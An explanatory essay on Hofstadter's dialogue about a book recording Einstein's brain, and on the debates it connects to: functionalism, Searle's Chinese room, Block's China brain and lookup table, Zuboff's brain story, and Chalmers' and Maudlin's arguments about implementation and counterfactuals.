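# Hofstadter's "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain": is a book of neural states a mind?

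## The dialogue and how the book works

"A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" is a philosophical dialogue by the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Its two speakers, Achilles and the Tortoise, discuss an imaginary book that records Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, with rules for how each neuron responds to the others. A patient enough reader could start from a question for Einstein, work through the rules with a pencil, and arrive at the reply Einstein would have given. The puzzle is whether anyone besides the reader has been thinking and, if so, who.

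The dialogue appeared as chapter 26 of *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology that Hofstadter edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It runs from page 430 to page 457, followed by a commentary headed "Reflections" that ends on page 460. The book's 27 pieces range from science fiction to academic philosophy, and all but one have such a commentary. Hofstadter's piece is in the last part, "The Inner Eye", two chapters after Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". The dialogue's characters, Achilles and the Tortoise, come from one of Zeno's paradoxes of motion. Lewis Carroll borrowed them in 1895 for a dialogue about logic, and Hofstadter had already used them throughout *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

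The conversation begins with recorded music. A gramophone record stores a whole performance as the shape of a groove in plastic, and a needle turns that shape back into sound. The two speakers then consider the idea that a book might store a brain in a similar way. They discuss what each neuron's page would have to contain, and how to turn speech into neural firings and back. Then they ask who is speaking when an answer comes out.

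Unlike a record, which plays the same notes whatever anyone in the room says, the Einstein book has to produce answers to questions that nobody ever asked Einstein. A transcript of his past brain activity could not supply these, so the book needs rules that determine what each neuron does next, whatever has just happened to it. Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), in the same anthology, is closer to the record because its scientists fire real neurons from a stored programme and the neurons no longer cause one another to fire. Hofstadter's book contains no neurons, but it still has the rules for how they affect one another.

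### Functionalism

The puzzle has force only if a mind could exist in something other than living tissue, and the usual reason for thinking so is functionalism. Functionalism holds that a state is a pain, a belief or a wish because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever material it occurs in. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. A creature with quite different chemistry could be in pain if it had a state with the same causes and effects. Relations among inner states count as well as outward behaviour, so a functionalist can hold that two things that give identical answers still differ mentally.

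Functionalism does not settle whether following a program is enough for a mind, since a functionalist could still insist that the right causes and effects need a body or a certain speed. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) gave the name "strong AI" to the further claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He rejected it with the case of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, without knowing any Chinese. The paper is chapter 22 of the same anthology. Searle also reviewed the anthology for The New York Review of Books, and took its main aim to be advancing the theory that minds just are computer programs of certain kinds. That is an opponent's description, but it fits the Einstein book well, since the book consists of little more than a program and its data.

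An old worry is that a functional description leaves something out. Dennett and Hofstadter (1981), in *Further Reading*, trace one version of it to John Locke in 1690. Two people learn the word "blue" by looking at clear skies and always use it in the same way, although the sky might look different to each of them. A visitor who asked the Einstein book about the colour of the sky would presumably get the right word, but the reply alone could not show whether anything looked blue to anyone.

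### What a page holds

Each neuron's page needs a threshold, which is the amount of incoming signal that makes the neuron fire. It also needs a list of the page numbers of the neurons that send signals to this one, with a strength for each connection. Some strengths have to be negative, because some neurons make others less likely to fire. Finally, the page needs a space to mark whether the neuron is firing now and a rule for changing the strengths as the brain learns.

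Some of this could be in ink, but the firing marks and connection strengths have to be in pencil because they change. The pencilled entries on all the pages at one moment make up the neural state, which consists of what every neuron is doing and the current strengths of the connections between them. The update rule is the instruction for getting from the present neural state, plus any new input, to the next one. The reader is whoever carries out this rule, and doesn't need to know German or physics or be interested in Einstein.

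The man in Searle's room has Chinese writing in front of him and matches it by shape, but the reader of the Einstein book doesn't handle words at all. The reader sees only page numbers, strengths and firing marks. Words appear only at the start and end of the process. For the question, a table pairs sounds with the neurons of the ear that respond to them. Each ear has roughly 30,000 nerve fibres running to the brain, most of them tuned to a narrow band of pitch, so somebody has to divide a spoken question into very short slices and mark which fibres fire in each one. For the answer, a second table links the neurons that drive the breath, larynx, tongue and lips to the positions those muscles would take, and links those positions to a sound. A machine could produce the sound, or a person could write it down.

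Real neurons are much more complicated than this. They have no common clock, their signals take different times to arrive, and hormones and other chemicals alter how whole regions respond. More entries on each page could account for these effects, as long as they follow rules that somebody can write down. Nobody has such a record for Einstein. The pathologist Thomas Harvey removed his brain in 1955, preserved it and cut it into blocks, which saved much of the anatomy but did not record the thresholds and connection strengths.

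### A book of three pages

Three neurons are enough to show the procedure. Each is a threshold neuron of the kind Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, which adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't.

Page A is a neuron in the ear, and input alone decides when it fires. Page B fires if it receives at least 3, and it gets 3 from A whenever A has fired. Page C is a neuron that moves the mouth. It fires if it receives at least 4, and it gets 2 from A and 2 from B. Every signal arrives one step after the firing that sent it. For page C, the update rule is therefore:

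C fires at the next step if 2*a* + *wb* ≥ 4

Here *a* is 1 if A is firing now and 0 if not, *b* is the same for B, and *w*, which starts at 2, is the strength of the connection from B to C. Suppose a sound makes A fire at steps 1 and 2.

| Step | A | B receives | B | C receives | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fires | 0 | silent | 0 | silent |
| 2 | fires | 3 | fires | 2 | silent |
| 3 | silent | 3 | fires | 4 | fires |
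| 4 | silent | 0 | silent | 2 | silent |

At step 3 the signals from A's second firing and B's first firing reach C together, and the mouth moves. If A fires only at step 1, the same two amounts reach C separately, 2 at step 2 and 2 at step 3. Neither is enough alone, so C does not fire. The little book gives different results for a long sound and a short one, though no single page contains a rule about length.

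The reader must move all 86 billion pages from one step to the next together, which in practice means keeping two columns, one for the present step and one for the next. Suppose that, for the short sound, the reader instead works page B first and replaces its old mark with the new one. On turning to page C, the reader would find B already firing, add its 2 to the 2 from A, and make C fire at step 2. The short sound would then get the response that belongs to the long one.

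So far, the exchange has left the book unchanged. It would change under a learning rule in which the reader adds 2 to the strength from B to C whenever C fires one step after B. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that connections in the brain strengthen in roughly this way, when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. In the run above, B fires at step 2 and C at step 3, so *w* goes up from 2 to 4.

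Even here, an update rule has to specify the order of events. B fires again at step 3, and its signal is on the way to C while the reader is making the correction. If the signal goes out at the old strength, C receives 2 at step 4 and does not fire, as in the table. If the reader corrects the number first, C receives 4, fires a second time, and *w* rises again to 6. In the table's version, the reader must also remember for one more step that B has fired, and that record is part of the neural state.

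Once all firing has stopped, A receives one short pulse at step 10. B fires at step 11. C receives 2 from A at that step, which is too little, but at step 12 it receives 4 from B and fires. Before the long sound, a pulse like this did nothing. The page numbers, thresholds and procedure are the same as before, and only one pencilled figure has changed. A visitor would have to restore the old figure to get the old response back.

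The same would go for the full book on a much larger scale. The reader could not put a question to it, note the answer, and then ask again as if for the first time, unless somebody had kept a copy of the earlier strengths. (The toy rule has an obvious defect, which is that *w* only ever goes up. A usable one would need a ceiling, or some way for connections to weaken.)

Memory can take the form of changed strengths or of activity that keeps itself going. If page B also sent a signal of 3 to itself, a single pulse from A would make B fire at every step from then on, with no change to any strength. Brains are full of loops, so the Einstein book would keep firing between questions, unlike the three-page book. A neural state has to include both the firing and the strengths, because two copies of the book with the same strengths could be in the middle of different thoughts.

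### The real scale

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In the 1980s the usual round figure was 100 billion, and the difference hardly matters here.

Three neurons that each either fire or stay silent have eight possible firing patterns, and someone could list all eight along with the pattern that follows each. For 86 billion neurons, the number of patterns is 2 to the power of 86 billion, which has about 26 billion digits, so no book could list them all. The Einstein book needs only one page per neuron because it gives a way to work out the next pattern from the present one, and the reader works out only the patterns that come up.

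One page is too little space to list the average neuron's connections. A page number in this book has eleven digits, and the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, or over a thousand per neuron on average, so such a list would fill several ordinary pages. For the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which can have more than 100,000 incoming connections each, it would fill hundreds. Even at one page per neuron, printed on both sides of ordinary paper, the book would be about 4,300 kilometres thick.

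The reading takes longer than the size suggests. A firing lasts about a thousandth of a second, so a thousand steps to each second of brain time is a reasonable choice. Suppose the reader can work one page per second:

86 billion pages × 1,000 steps = 86 trillion seconds, or about 2.7 million years

That is for one second of Einstein's thought. An exchange with a two-second question, a one-second pause and a three-second answer would take the reader about 16 million years.

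A page per second is also optimistic, because each page lists many connections. If the reader can add only one connection per second, working through the hundred trillion connections takes about three billion years for each second of thought. The reader can skip a silent neuron's outgoing connections, since it sends nothing. If neurons fire about once a second on average, which is a rough guess, this cuts the work by a factor of a thousand, to around three million years.

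The answer is the same whether a step takes a thousandth of a second or 2,700 years, because the rules only count steps. Slowing down only some of the pages would change it. The scientists in *The Story of a Brain* meet this problem when they plan to join two separated halves of a brain with wires. Signals crossing by wire would arrive slightly late while the rest of the brain ran at its normal speed, which would garble the pattern. In the Einstein book, every part of the process runs at the reader's pace, so the signals keep their order.

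More readers would speed this up. If eight billion people shared the book, each would have about eleven pages, and a second of Einstein's thought would take three hours, not counting the time needed to pass the results around.

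## Is it the book, the reader or the whole that thinks?

When a reader gets an answer from the Einstein book, the thinking could belong to the book, the reader, or the two working together.

A closed book might have Einstein's beliefs in the way that a sleeper has beliefs. Einstein still knew German when he was in a dreamless sleep, and whatever in his connection strengths made up that knowledge is also in the book. It is harder to say that the closed book thinks, because thinking takes time and one thought leads to another, while the pencil marks stay the same until somebody changes them.

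The reader does all the work and is the only part of the arrangement that certainly has a mind. But the reader needs no German and may have no idea what the finished answer was about. A single step would also take about 55 readers, one after another, each working for fifty years without sleep, so none of them would be there for a whole word, let alone a whole thought.

The remaining candidate is the book while someone is operating it. A functionalist will favour it because the neural states have their causes and effects only when the pages and the reader are both involved. Searle's argument is also strongest against this candidate.

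### The Chinese room

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story.

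Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the shapes in one batch with those in another. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he passes back "answers". Eventually the rules get so good, and he gets so quick at following them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands. In Chinese, he has everything a program could give him but still understands nothing. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, whoever or whatever runs it.

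The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head. He could then work outdoors. The system would be entirely inside him, but he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle sees nothing else in the system that could understand it.

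Hofstadter rightly objects that no human being could memorise so much, but this is a weak objection because his own thought experiment relies on a book that takes millions of years to answer a question. A stronger objection is that what is true of the person need not be true of the process the person carries out. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in a *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), accepted the memorising and kept the systems reply. On his account, the man would be running an interpreter, which is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. An interpreter can run a chess program without containing any information about chess. In the same way, a person who had memorised the Einstein book could answer a question about childhood in English from their own memories, and one in German, after a great deal of silent arithmetic, with a story about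 Munich.

Searle had considered a version of this, on which the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this seems to describe what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, which nobody disputes. Searle also objected that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, when the question is whether right answers are enough. This objection is fair against the Chinese room but weaker against the Einstein book, because the book also reproduces the organisation of a brain that understood German.

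Searle also worried that the systems reply would spread minds everywhere. Under some description a stomach takes in information, processes it and puts out a result, so by the same reasoning it should understand something too. Hofstadter answers, in the commentary that follows Searle's paper in the anthology, that anyone can read a mind into a stomach by inventing the code afterwards, just as one could find a Chopin concerto in the bubbles of a fizzy drink. A fair reading has to fix the code in advance and keep it constant. The Einstein book meets this condition, since the tables linking sounds to nerve fibres and muscles to speech are complete before the visitor asks anything.

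### Water pipes

The brain simulator reply, which Searle also discusses, is closer to Hofstadter's book. It holds that a program would understand Chinese if it copied the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker read a story and answered questions about it. Anyone who denied this would seem to have to deny that the speaker understood.

Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to suggest, because strong AI appealed to people by promising to explain the mind without explaining the brain. The same could be said of the Einstein book, which copies a whole brain without explaining how its owner reasoned. He then imagines a man operating a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and once he has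 done so, an answer in Chinese comes out of the pipes. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together do. In his view, the pipes copy only the pattern of neuron firings and leave out the brain's power to produce thoughts.

Searle's system of water pipes would be very nearly the Einstein book if its pipes were pages and its valve positions were pencil marks. If anything, the book is a poorer candidate for a mind, because water runs from pipe to pipe by itself, while a signal gets from one page to another only if the reader carries it. Searle's objection to the pipes therefore applies to the book as well.

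His case is weaker here than in the Chinese room, where he could appeal to what the man would honestly report about himself. In the network, the man does the job of a cell's chemistry, which nobody expects to know Chinese, so his report is little evidence about the network. That leaves the feeling that plumbing is the wrong sort of thing to understand a language, but someone who had never heard that brains think might feel the same way about brain tissue.

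### Hofstadter's adjustable settings

Hofstadter thinks Searle has chosen an example in which it is easy to sympathise with the man and hard to sympathise with anyone else. He treats the Chinese room as one of a family of thought experiments, produced by turning five knobs. They control the material, the level of detail at which the model copies the brain, the model's physical size, the speed, and the "demon" who does the work (both its size and whether it is alive). He names the Einstein dialogue as one combination of settings and a case by the philosopher John Haugeland as another.

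In Haugeland's thought experiment, a woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another. A tiny, extremely fast demon in her brain stimulates the next neuron whenever a signal should have reached it, so her brain runs just as it would if she were healthy.

| Setting | Chinese room | Einstein book | Haugeland's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | paper and symbols | paper and symbols | neurons and chemicals |
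| Level of detail | concepts and ideas | neurons firing | neurons firing |
| Physical size | a room | thousands of kilometres of pages | a brain |
| Demon | human-sized person | human-sized person | tiny demon |
| Speed | one operation every few seconds | one page per second | fast enough to keep up with a brain |

Searle agrees that Haugeland's woman understands. Hofstadter takes this as an admission, because Searle would ignore the demon if he protested that she was a mere puppet, yet Searle insists on listening to the man in the Chinese room. In The New York Review of Books in April 1982, Searle denied that he had conceded anything. He argued that the woman still has a human brain with its particular causal powers, whereas the systems reply is meant to hold for a system made of any substance.

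We can change Haugeland's case one feature at a time until it becomes the Einstein book, and ask at which step there would no longer be a mind. Hofstadter begins with size and speed. He enlarges the woman's brain to the size of the Earth and has a human-sized demon work at a human pace. Real neurons would not function at that size, but if they did, it is hard to see why being big should stop her thinking. Slowness would cut her off from other people, who would die long before she finished a sentence, but it would not change the order of events in her brain, just as it does not in the Einstein book.

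Replacing the living demon with a machine makes little difference to Hofstadter or Searle. Hofstadter calls the demon's being alive a misleading side issue. Searle holds that a computer running his Chinese program would have nothing that he lacked. One advantage of having a machine turn the pages of the Einstein book is that nobody would be tempted to look for Einstein's thoughts in the reader.

Searle would say that the book has no mind because it is made of the wrong material. He lists stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes as the wrong kind of stuff, and paper pages surely belong with them. However, he does not require living cells. In a letter about a 1990 review in The New York Review of Books, he denied ever holding that being made of transistors would prevent a computer from being conscious. He thought that anything with the relevant causal powers would do, and that which materials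 have them is an empirical question.

Zenon Pylyshyn, in a reply to Searle's 1980 paper, imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. The person would go on talking as before. Pylyshyn asked whether Searle would say that at some point the words stopped meaning anything to the speaker.

Haugeland's demon raises the same difficulty without chips. At first he only carries signals between neurons, and each neuron still adds up its inputs and fires. If he then takes over the adding, and later the firing, the neurons only record their state, as a page in the Einstein book does. Searle accepts the beginning of this series and rejects the end, but gives no principle for where to stop. That does not prove him wrong, because a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, as with baldness. It does make the "causal powers"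 hard to specify.

A functionalist has more reason to worry about the level of detail. If thinking depends on how hormones spread through a region of the brain, a book that leaves out hormones might lose some of the relations that make a state a thought or a feeling, and still give good answers for a while. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) say that simulation is almost always approximate, whereas the emulation of one computer by another is "in a deep sense exact". The Einstein book would have to be exact in this sense at whatever level matters, and nobody knows what level that is. Extra detail makes no difference to Searle, who grants that a computer could simulate the brain's operations in the same sense that it can simulate the weather (Searle, 2002).

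### A nation of people as a brain

Hofstadter's list of knobs doesn't include one for the number of demons. Ned Block had already varied that number in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagines giving each of the billion people in China a two-way radio. Each person watches for certain signals and sends others in response, and satellites display a sign of the overall state for everyone to see. Together they control an artificial body for an hour, and their signals have the same functional organisation as the states of a human mind. In many retellings, each person plays the part of a single neuron. Sharing the Einstein book among eight billion readers would be much the same arrangement.

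Block doubted that the nation would have any mental states, and especially that it would have feelings. The citizens might be bored or amused, but functionalism seems to imply that if someone pinched the artificial body, there would also be a pain that none of them felt. Block took this as a reason to doubt functionalism.

A functionalist can answer that Block has us looking for the pain in the wrong place. Like Block, Leibniz looked inside the system when he imagined, in 1714, a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor who walked in would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would see nothing that explained one either, and brains do have perceptions. So failing to find a pain among the citizens is weak evidence that the nation has none. This reply weakens Block's intuition but gives no positive reason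 to think that the nation feels pain.

Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, had suggested a different solution, a rule that nothing can have a mind if its parts have minds of their own. In the case of the Einstein book, this would strangely mean that a human reader prevents Einstein from thinking but a page-turning machine does not. Block considered the rule arbitrary. He imagined a person's body gradually coming to consist of tiny crewed spaceships that behaved exactly like ordinary particles. It seems wrong to say that the crews would stop the person from thinking.

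### Simulating a thing and producing it

In his review in The New York Review of Books, Searle argued mainly from the difference between simulating something and producing it. A computer model of a fire does not burn down the neighbourhood, and a model of lactation produces no milk. Searle applied this to thirst, whose chemistry is partly known. The kidneys release renin, which leads to the formation of angiotensin, which acts on the hypothalamus and triggers a series of neuron firings. A programmer could model these steps and have the computer print a request for a drink, but that would give nobody a reason to think the computer was thirsty. Searle then imagined running the program on a machine built from millions of old beer cans, which bang together in place of neurons firing. He thought his opponents had to say that these cans *must* be thirsty, since their theory holds that thirst is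 just a matter of running the right program.

Functionalists can accept what Searle says about fire and milk, but some things do survive being simulated. When a computer simulates a pocket calculator working out 3 × 3, the 9 it gives is as good as any other. A song is the same song whether someone sings it or a gramophone plays it. Searle mentions in his review that the editors of *The Mind's I* ask whether the mind is more like milk or a song, and expect the reader to choose the song.

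He replied that the calculator has no idea that "9" means 9. The sum is real, but only the person holding the calculator understands it. The example shows that a simulation can be the real thing when only the pattern matters, but it leaves open whether only the pattern matters in understanding. The answer may also differ between mental states. Working out a proof looks a good deal like calculation, whereas thirst has much to do with kidneys, which the Einstein book lacks. One speaker in the dialogue similarly remarks that the book has no interest in feeling an ache in legs it doesn't have.

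The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Dennett, with a reply by Searle, on 24 June 1982. The exchange partly concerned a misquotation. Searle had written "bits of paper", but Hofstadter's commentary attributed the phrase "a few slips of paper" to him five times. Searle accused the editors of fabricating the phrase. Dennett apologised for the error, denied that it was deliberate, and said correcting it would not require changing another word of the argument.

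Dennett's more important point was about levels. He suggested thinking of the system in the Chinese room as a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds more like something with powers the person lacks. He also recalled claiming in an earlier exchange that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle had compared this to saying that a man digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett pointed out that the comparison depends on the verb, since no part of a man *enjoys* a pizza.

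Searle replied that he had never denied that wholes can have properties their parts lack, as water is liquid though its molecules are not. He objected that the whole system has no more means of attaching meaning to the Chinese symbols than the man has. This is probably his best reply, and anyone who thinks the Einstein book understands German should have to explain how it attaches meaning to German words. A functionalist would answer that Einstein did so through the way his neurons affected one another and his senses. On this view the book reproduces those effects, but Searle would say that it reproduces only a description of them.

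Dennett also argued that a running program has real effects. For example, a computer that runs an oil refinery actually controls it rather than simulating control. Searle had admitted in conversation that a program could in principle control a human body as well as a brain does, so Dennett asked what other powers the brain could have, and where their physical effects would show up. Searle compared the program and the brain to steam and electric locomotives, which can pull the same train at the same speed but work on different principles.

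Neither argument fits the Einstein book perfectly. The book is far too slow to control a body or a refinery, so it lacks powers that Dennett's argument relies on. The locomotive example shows that identical behaviour can have different inner causes, but the book copies the brain's inner organisation as well as its behaviour.

In the abstract of his 1980 paper, Searle rests his argument on two propositions. The first is that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. Dennett and Hofstadter do not object to that as a claim about brains, but they dispute the second proposition, that running a program is never enough by itself. Applied to the Einstein book, the disputed proposition means that no pattern of causes and effects could be enough for thought if it were carried out only by a reader with pencil and paper.

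## Does the page-turning have to be done?

Suppose Searle is wrong and the Einstein book does think while a reader operates it. Someone could produce the same answer with less work, and it isn't obvious how much of the work could be skipped before the thinking stopped.

It helps to separate four cases. In the first, the book lies unread. In the second, a reader works it by its rules. In the third, a replay, the reader has a list of all the neural states from an earlier session and copies them into the book one after another without working any of them out. In the fourth, the reader has no neuron pages, only a lookup table that pairs every possible conversation so far with a ready-made reply.

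In the three-page book, a long sound made A fire at steps 1 and 2, so a stored list of that run would read "A at 1 and 2, B at 2 and 3, C at 3". If a visitor makes the same long sound, copying the list gives the right result. But if the visitor makes a short sound, so that A is silent at step 2, a reader who copies B and C from the list will make C fire at step 3, when under the rules it would have stayed silent.

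A lookup table would get both sounds right without mentioning page B. It would have one line for the long sound, which makes C fire at step 3, and one for the short sound, which does nothing. However, the three-page book can learn, so its response to a sound depends on what came before, and the table would have to list whole histories. To cover 12 steps it would need 4,096 lines, one for each pattern of sound and silence, and each further step would double the number.

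| Case | Goes through the neural states? | Works out each state from the last? | Right reply to a new question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread book | no | no | no |
| Book worked by its rules | yes | yes | yes |
| Replay | yes | no | no |
| Lookup table | no | no | yes |

### Ready-made replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used a lookup table to argue that a machine could converse well without being intelligent. He was attacking a view based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Block's example, programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. They might keep that party's remarks consistent by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks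 one at random and types the second sentence. It repeats this each time the judge replies, searching for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

The machine would pass a one-hour test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of every clever remark. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The games would be brilliant, but they wouldn't show that the person in the middle was good at chess. Block also says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because all it does is search a list.

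An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's test takes about a hundred of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. This seems right, and anyone who takes the Einstein book seriously can't easily object to the machine's size. But if nothing real could converse in this way, sensible conversation could still be good evidence of a mind in anything we are likely to meet.

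Block also calls a machine much closer to the Einstein book "arguably" unintelligent. It would contain a theory of how neurons work and a record of the current state of all of yours, and it would compute how those states change. His reason is that working with descriptions of someone's thinking need not itself be thinking, but he admits that he doesn't have the space to argue for this properly. In a footnote he allows that some systems that manipulate symbols would be intelligent. He rejects those whose states do not affect one another in the way that our mental states do. By that test the Einstein book has a fair claim to intelligence and the lookup table has none, since a mark on one page of the book affects the marks on others much as one neuron affects its neighbours.

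### A brain in pieces

A replay is harder to judge than a lookup table because it does go through the right neural states. *The Story of a Brain* explores what follows if going through those states is enough for experience. A rich young man is dying of a disease that has spared only his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and use a machine to give it the firing patterns of pleasant experiences. They all believe his experience depends on the pattern of firing. When a drunken watchman splits the brain in two, they try to restore the pattern by any means available. One of them, Cassander, keeps warning that they may be removing something essential.

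| What the scientists give up | How they do it | Should a functionalist agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness of the parts | propose joining the halves by wire or radio | yes, if the signals keep their order |
| Causal connection | attach devices that play stored signals to each half | no |
| Timing | run the two halves on different days | no, if one half is supposed to affect the other |
| Layout | stop keeping the halves face to face | yes |
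| Identity of the neurons | replace a worn neuron with another of the same kind | yes, if the new one takes over the old one's connections |

Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath and attendant, and billions of people are taking part. The attendants again fire the neurons in the right order, without asking why order should matter when so little else does. An attendant called Spoilar is about to lend his neuron to a neighbour whose bath has broken when it occurs to him that if any neuron of the right type will do, wherever it is, one neuron can stand in for all the others of its type. If timing doesn't matter either, that neuron needs to fire only once. A single firing of each type of neuron would then be enough for every possible experience, and the attendants' own heads already supply those firings. Spoilar's experiences would therefore give him no reason to believe in anything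 beyond those firings, including the physiology that the project was based on.

A functionalist should stop the scientists when they give up causal connection. When wires join the halves, a firing on the left makes a neuron on the right fire, but once the right half has a stored programme, its neuron will fire whatever the left half does. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the same diagnosis in a footnote to *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). With the signals stored, it is no longer true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not. The later steps depend on this one, because the scientists can run the halves on different days only once the halves have stopped affecting each other.

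In their Reflections on the story, Hofstadter and Dennett mostly make fun of its ending. They imagine a man who claims to own an exact marble replica of Michelangelo's *David* and shows his visitor a huge rectangular block, saying he hasn't unpacked it yet. They also ask whether publishers could print the alphabet once instead of printing books. The jokes rightly show that arrangement matters, but they are no objection to the replay, which keeps every firing in its place.

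They also ask what would have to be inside the devices that supply the signals, and compare these devices to cartridges that could keep a television going without any stations. To make such cartridges, somebody would have to film real events or make up a whole world in convincing detail. Similarly, a replay of the Einstein book needs a list of states. The practical way to get that list is to work the book first, and if there was any thinking, it may have happened then.

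In *Minds and Material Composition*, James Blackmon (2010) calls what the replay lacks the *spread* of activation. He imagines a master computer that fires every neuron of a brain at the right moment, while the neurons send nothing to one another. The brain has the right *pattern* of activation but no spread, like a theatre sign whose lights seem to move although no bulb lights the next. If the pattern were enough for experience, the neurons could be scattered from Mars to Venus. The computer would not even be needed, since neurons in many different people's heads must sometimes happen to fire in the right pattern, and each such collection would have its own experience.

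Requiring spread avoids this, but Blackmon thinks it has a problem too. Suppose the computer is firing your neurons in their usual places, then switches off just as they regain their connections. You would wake up, although no neuron had done anything differently. He suggests that both the neurons and the signals passing between them may be part of what has the experience. If so, leaving out the reader's sums in the Einstein book would leave out part of the thinker, because the reader carries those signals.

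### What would have happened

David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains more exactly what is wrong with a replay. He was answering Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism and claimed that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so we can call its condition in the first minute A, in the second B, in the third A, and so on. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the program requires. If Putnam's claim were true and running the right program were enough for a mind, rocks would have minds.

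Chalmers replies that Putnam has only matched the rock to the record of one run. To run the program, the rock would have to go into state B whenever it was in state A, however it got there, and the same would have to hold for all the program's other transitions, including any that never come up. A replay doesn't meet this condition, and Chalmers says a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states that he does without being a cognitive system.

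A lookup table does better, since it has the right reply for any input. To deal with such cases, Chalmers adds that the states must have parts. Each part must occupy its own region of the physical system, and its next value must depend on the present values of the others as the program specifies. The three-page book meets this condition, but a table with no entry for B does not. The Einstein book, with a page for each neuron, is an almost perfect example of a system that meets it. Chalmers says that the marks on paper in the Chinese room affect one another just as silicon chips or neurons do, and that we should expect a second mind there besides the man's.

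Chalmers admits that his definition still includes some systems it shouldn't, in which every part records what all the parts were doing before. These aren't a problem in practice, because a system with three parts would have to triple in size at every step.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that over a limited period any open physical system matches the record of a program's run on a particular input. He concludes that functionalism can never explain feelings or visual experiences. Chalmers would answer that matching the record isn't enough, because the system must also be able to respond correctly to other inputs. But it is fair to ask why a person's experience now should depend on what would have happened if someone had said something else, and Maudlin had already turned this question into an argument.

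### Idle machinery

Maudlin sets out three claims that he thinks cannot all be true:

1. Any system that runs a suitable program on suitable data has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
2. Nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a computation that is more than trivial.
3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

The first two are part of the theory that minds depend on computation. The third implies that an object that never affects a system cannot change that system's experience.

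To show the conflict, Maudlin describes a clockwork machine called Klara, which runs the toothache program and whose memory is a set of water troughs, each either full or empty. His second machine, Olympia, is at first only an arm that moves along a row of troughs, filling or emptying each one as Klara did on one run. The troughs are arranged in the order in which Klara visited them, and the arm would do the same thing whatever was in them beforehand. It only replays Klara's run, so nobody who believes the second claim should think that it has a toothache.

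Maudlin next adds a copy of Klara at each trough. A block of wood between its gears holds each copy at the stage Klara had reached there on the original run, and a chain joins the block to a float in the trough. If the water level differs from the level on the original run, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over from the arm. Olympia now responds correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it is running the program. But on the original data the floats and copies don't move, and the arm does just what it did before. The first claim implies that Olympia now has a toothache, but the third implies that the idle copies cannot have given it one.

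The toothache could end without anyone removing the copies. Somebody could hang a thin piece of metal between each copy's gears, touching nothing, so that the gears would jam if they began to turn. Or the chains could rust until any pull would break them. In either case Olympia would no longer be running the program, and the toothache would have to stop, although nothing in the machine had moved differently.

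The Einstein book could have its own Olympia, with a reader who has both the rules and the list of states stored from an earlier session. At each step, the reader checks whether the input matches the list. If it does, the reader copies the next state, and if not, the reader goes back to the rules. With the three-page book, this reader would copy everything for a long sound, but would notice at step 2 that a short sound was different and would correctly leave C silent. If somebody secretly glued the rule pages together, the reader would still make exactly the same movements for the long sound, so it is hard to believe that the glue could end a thought.

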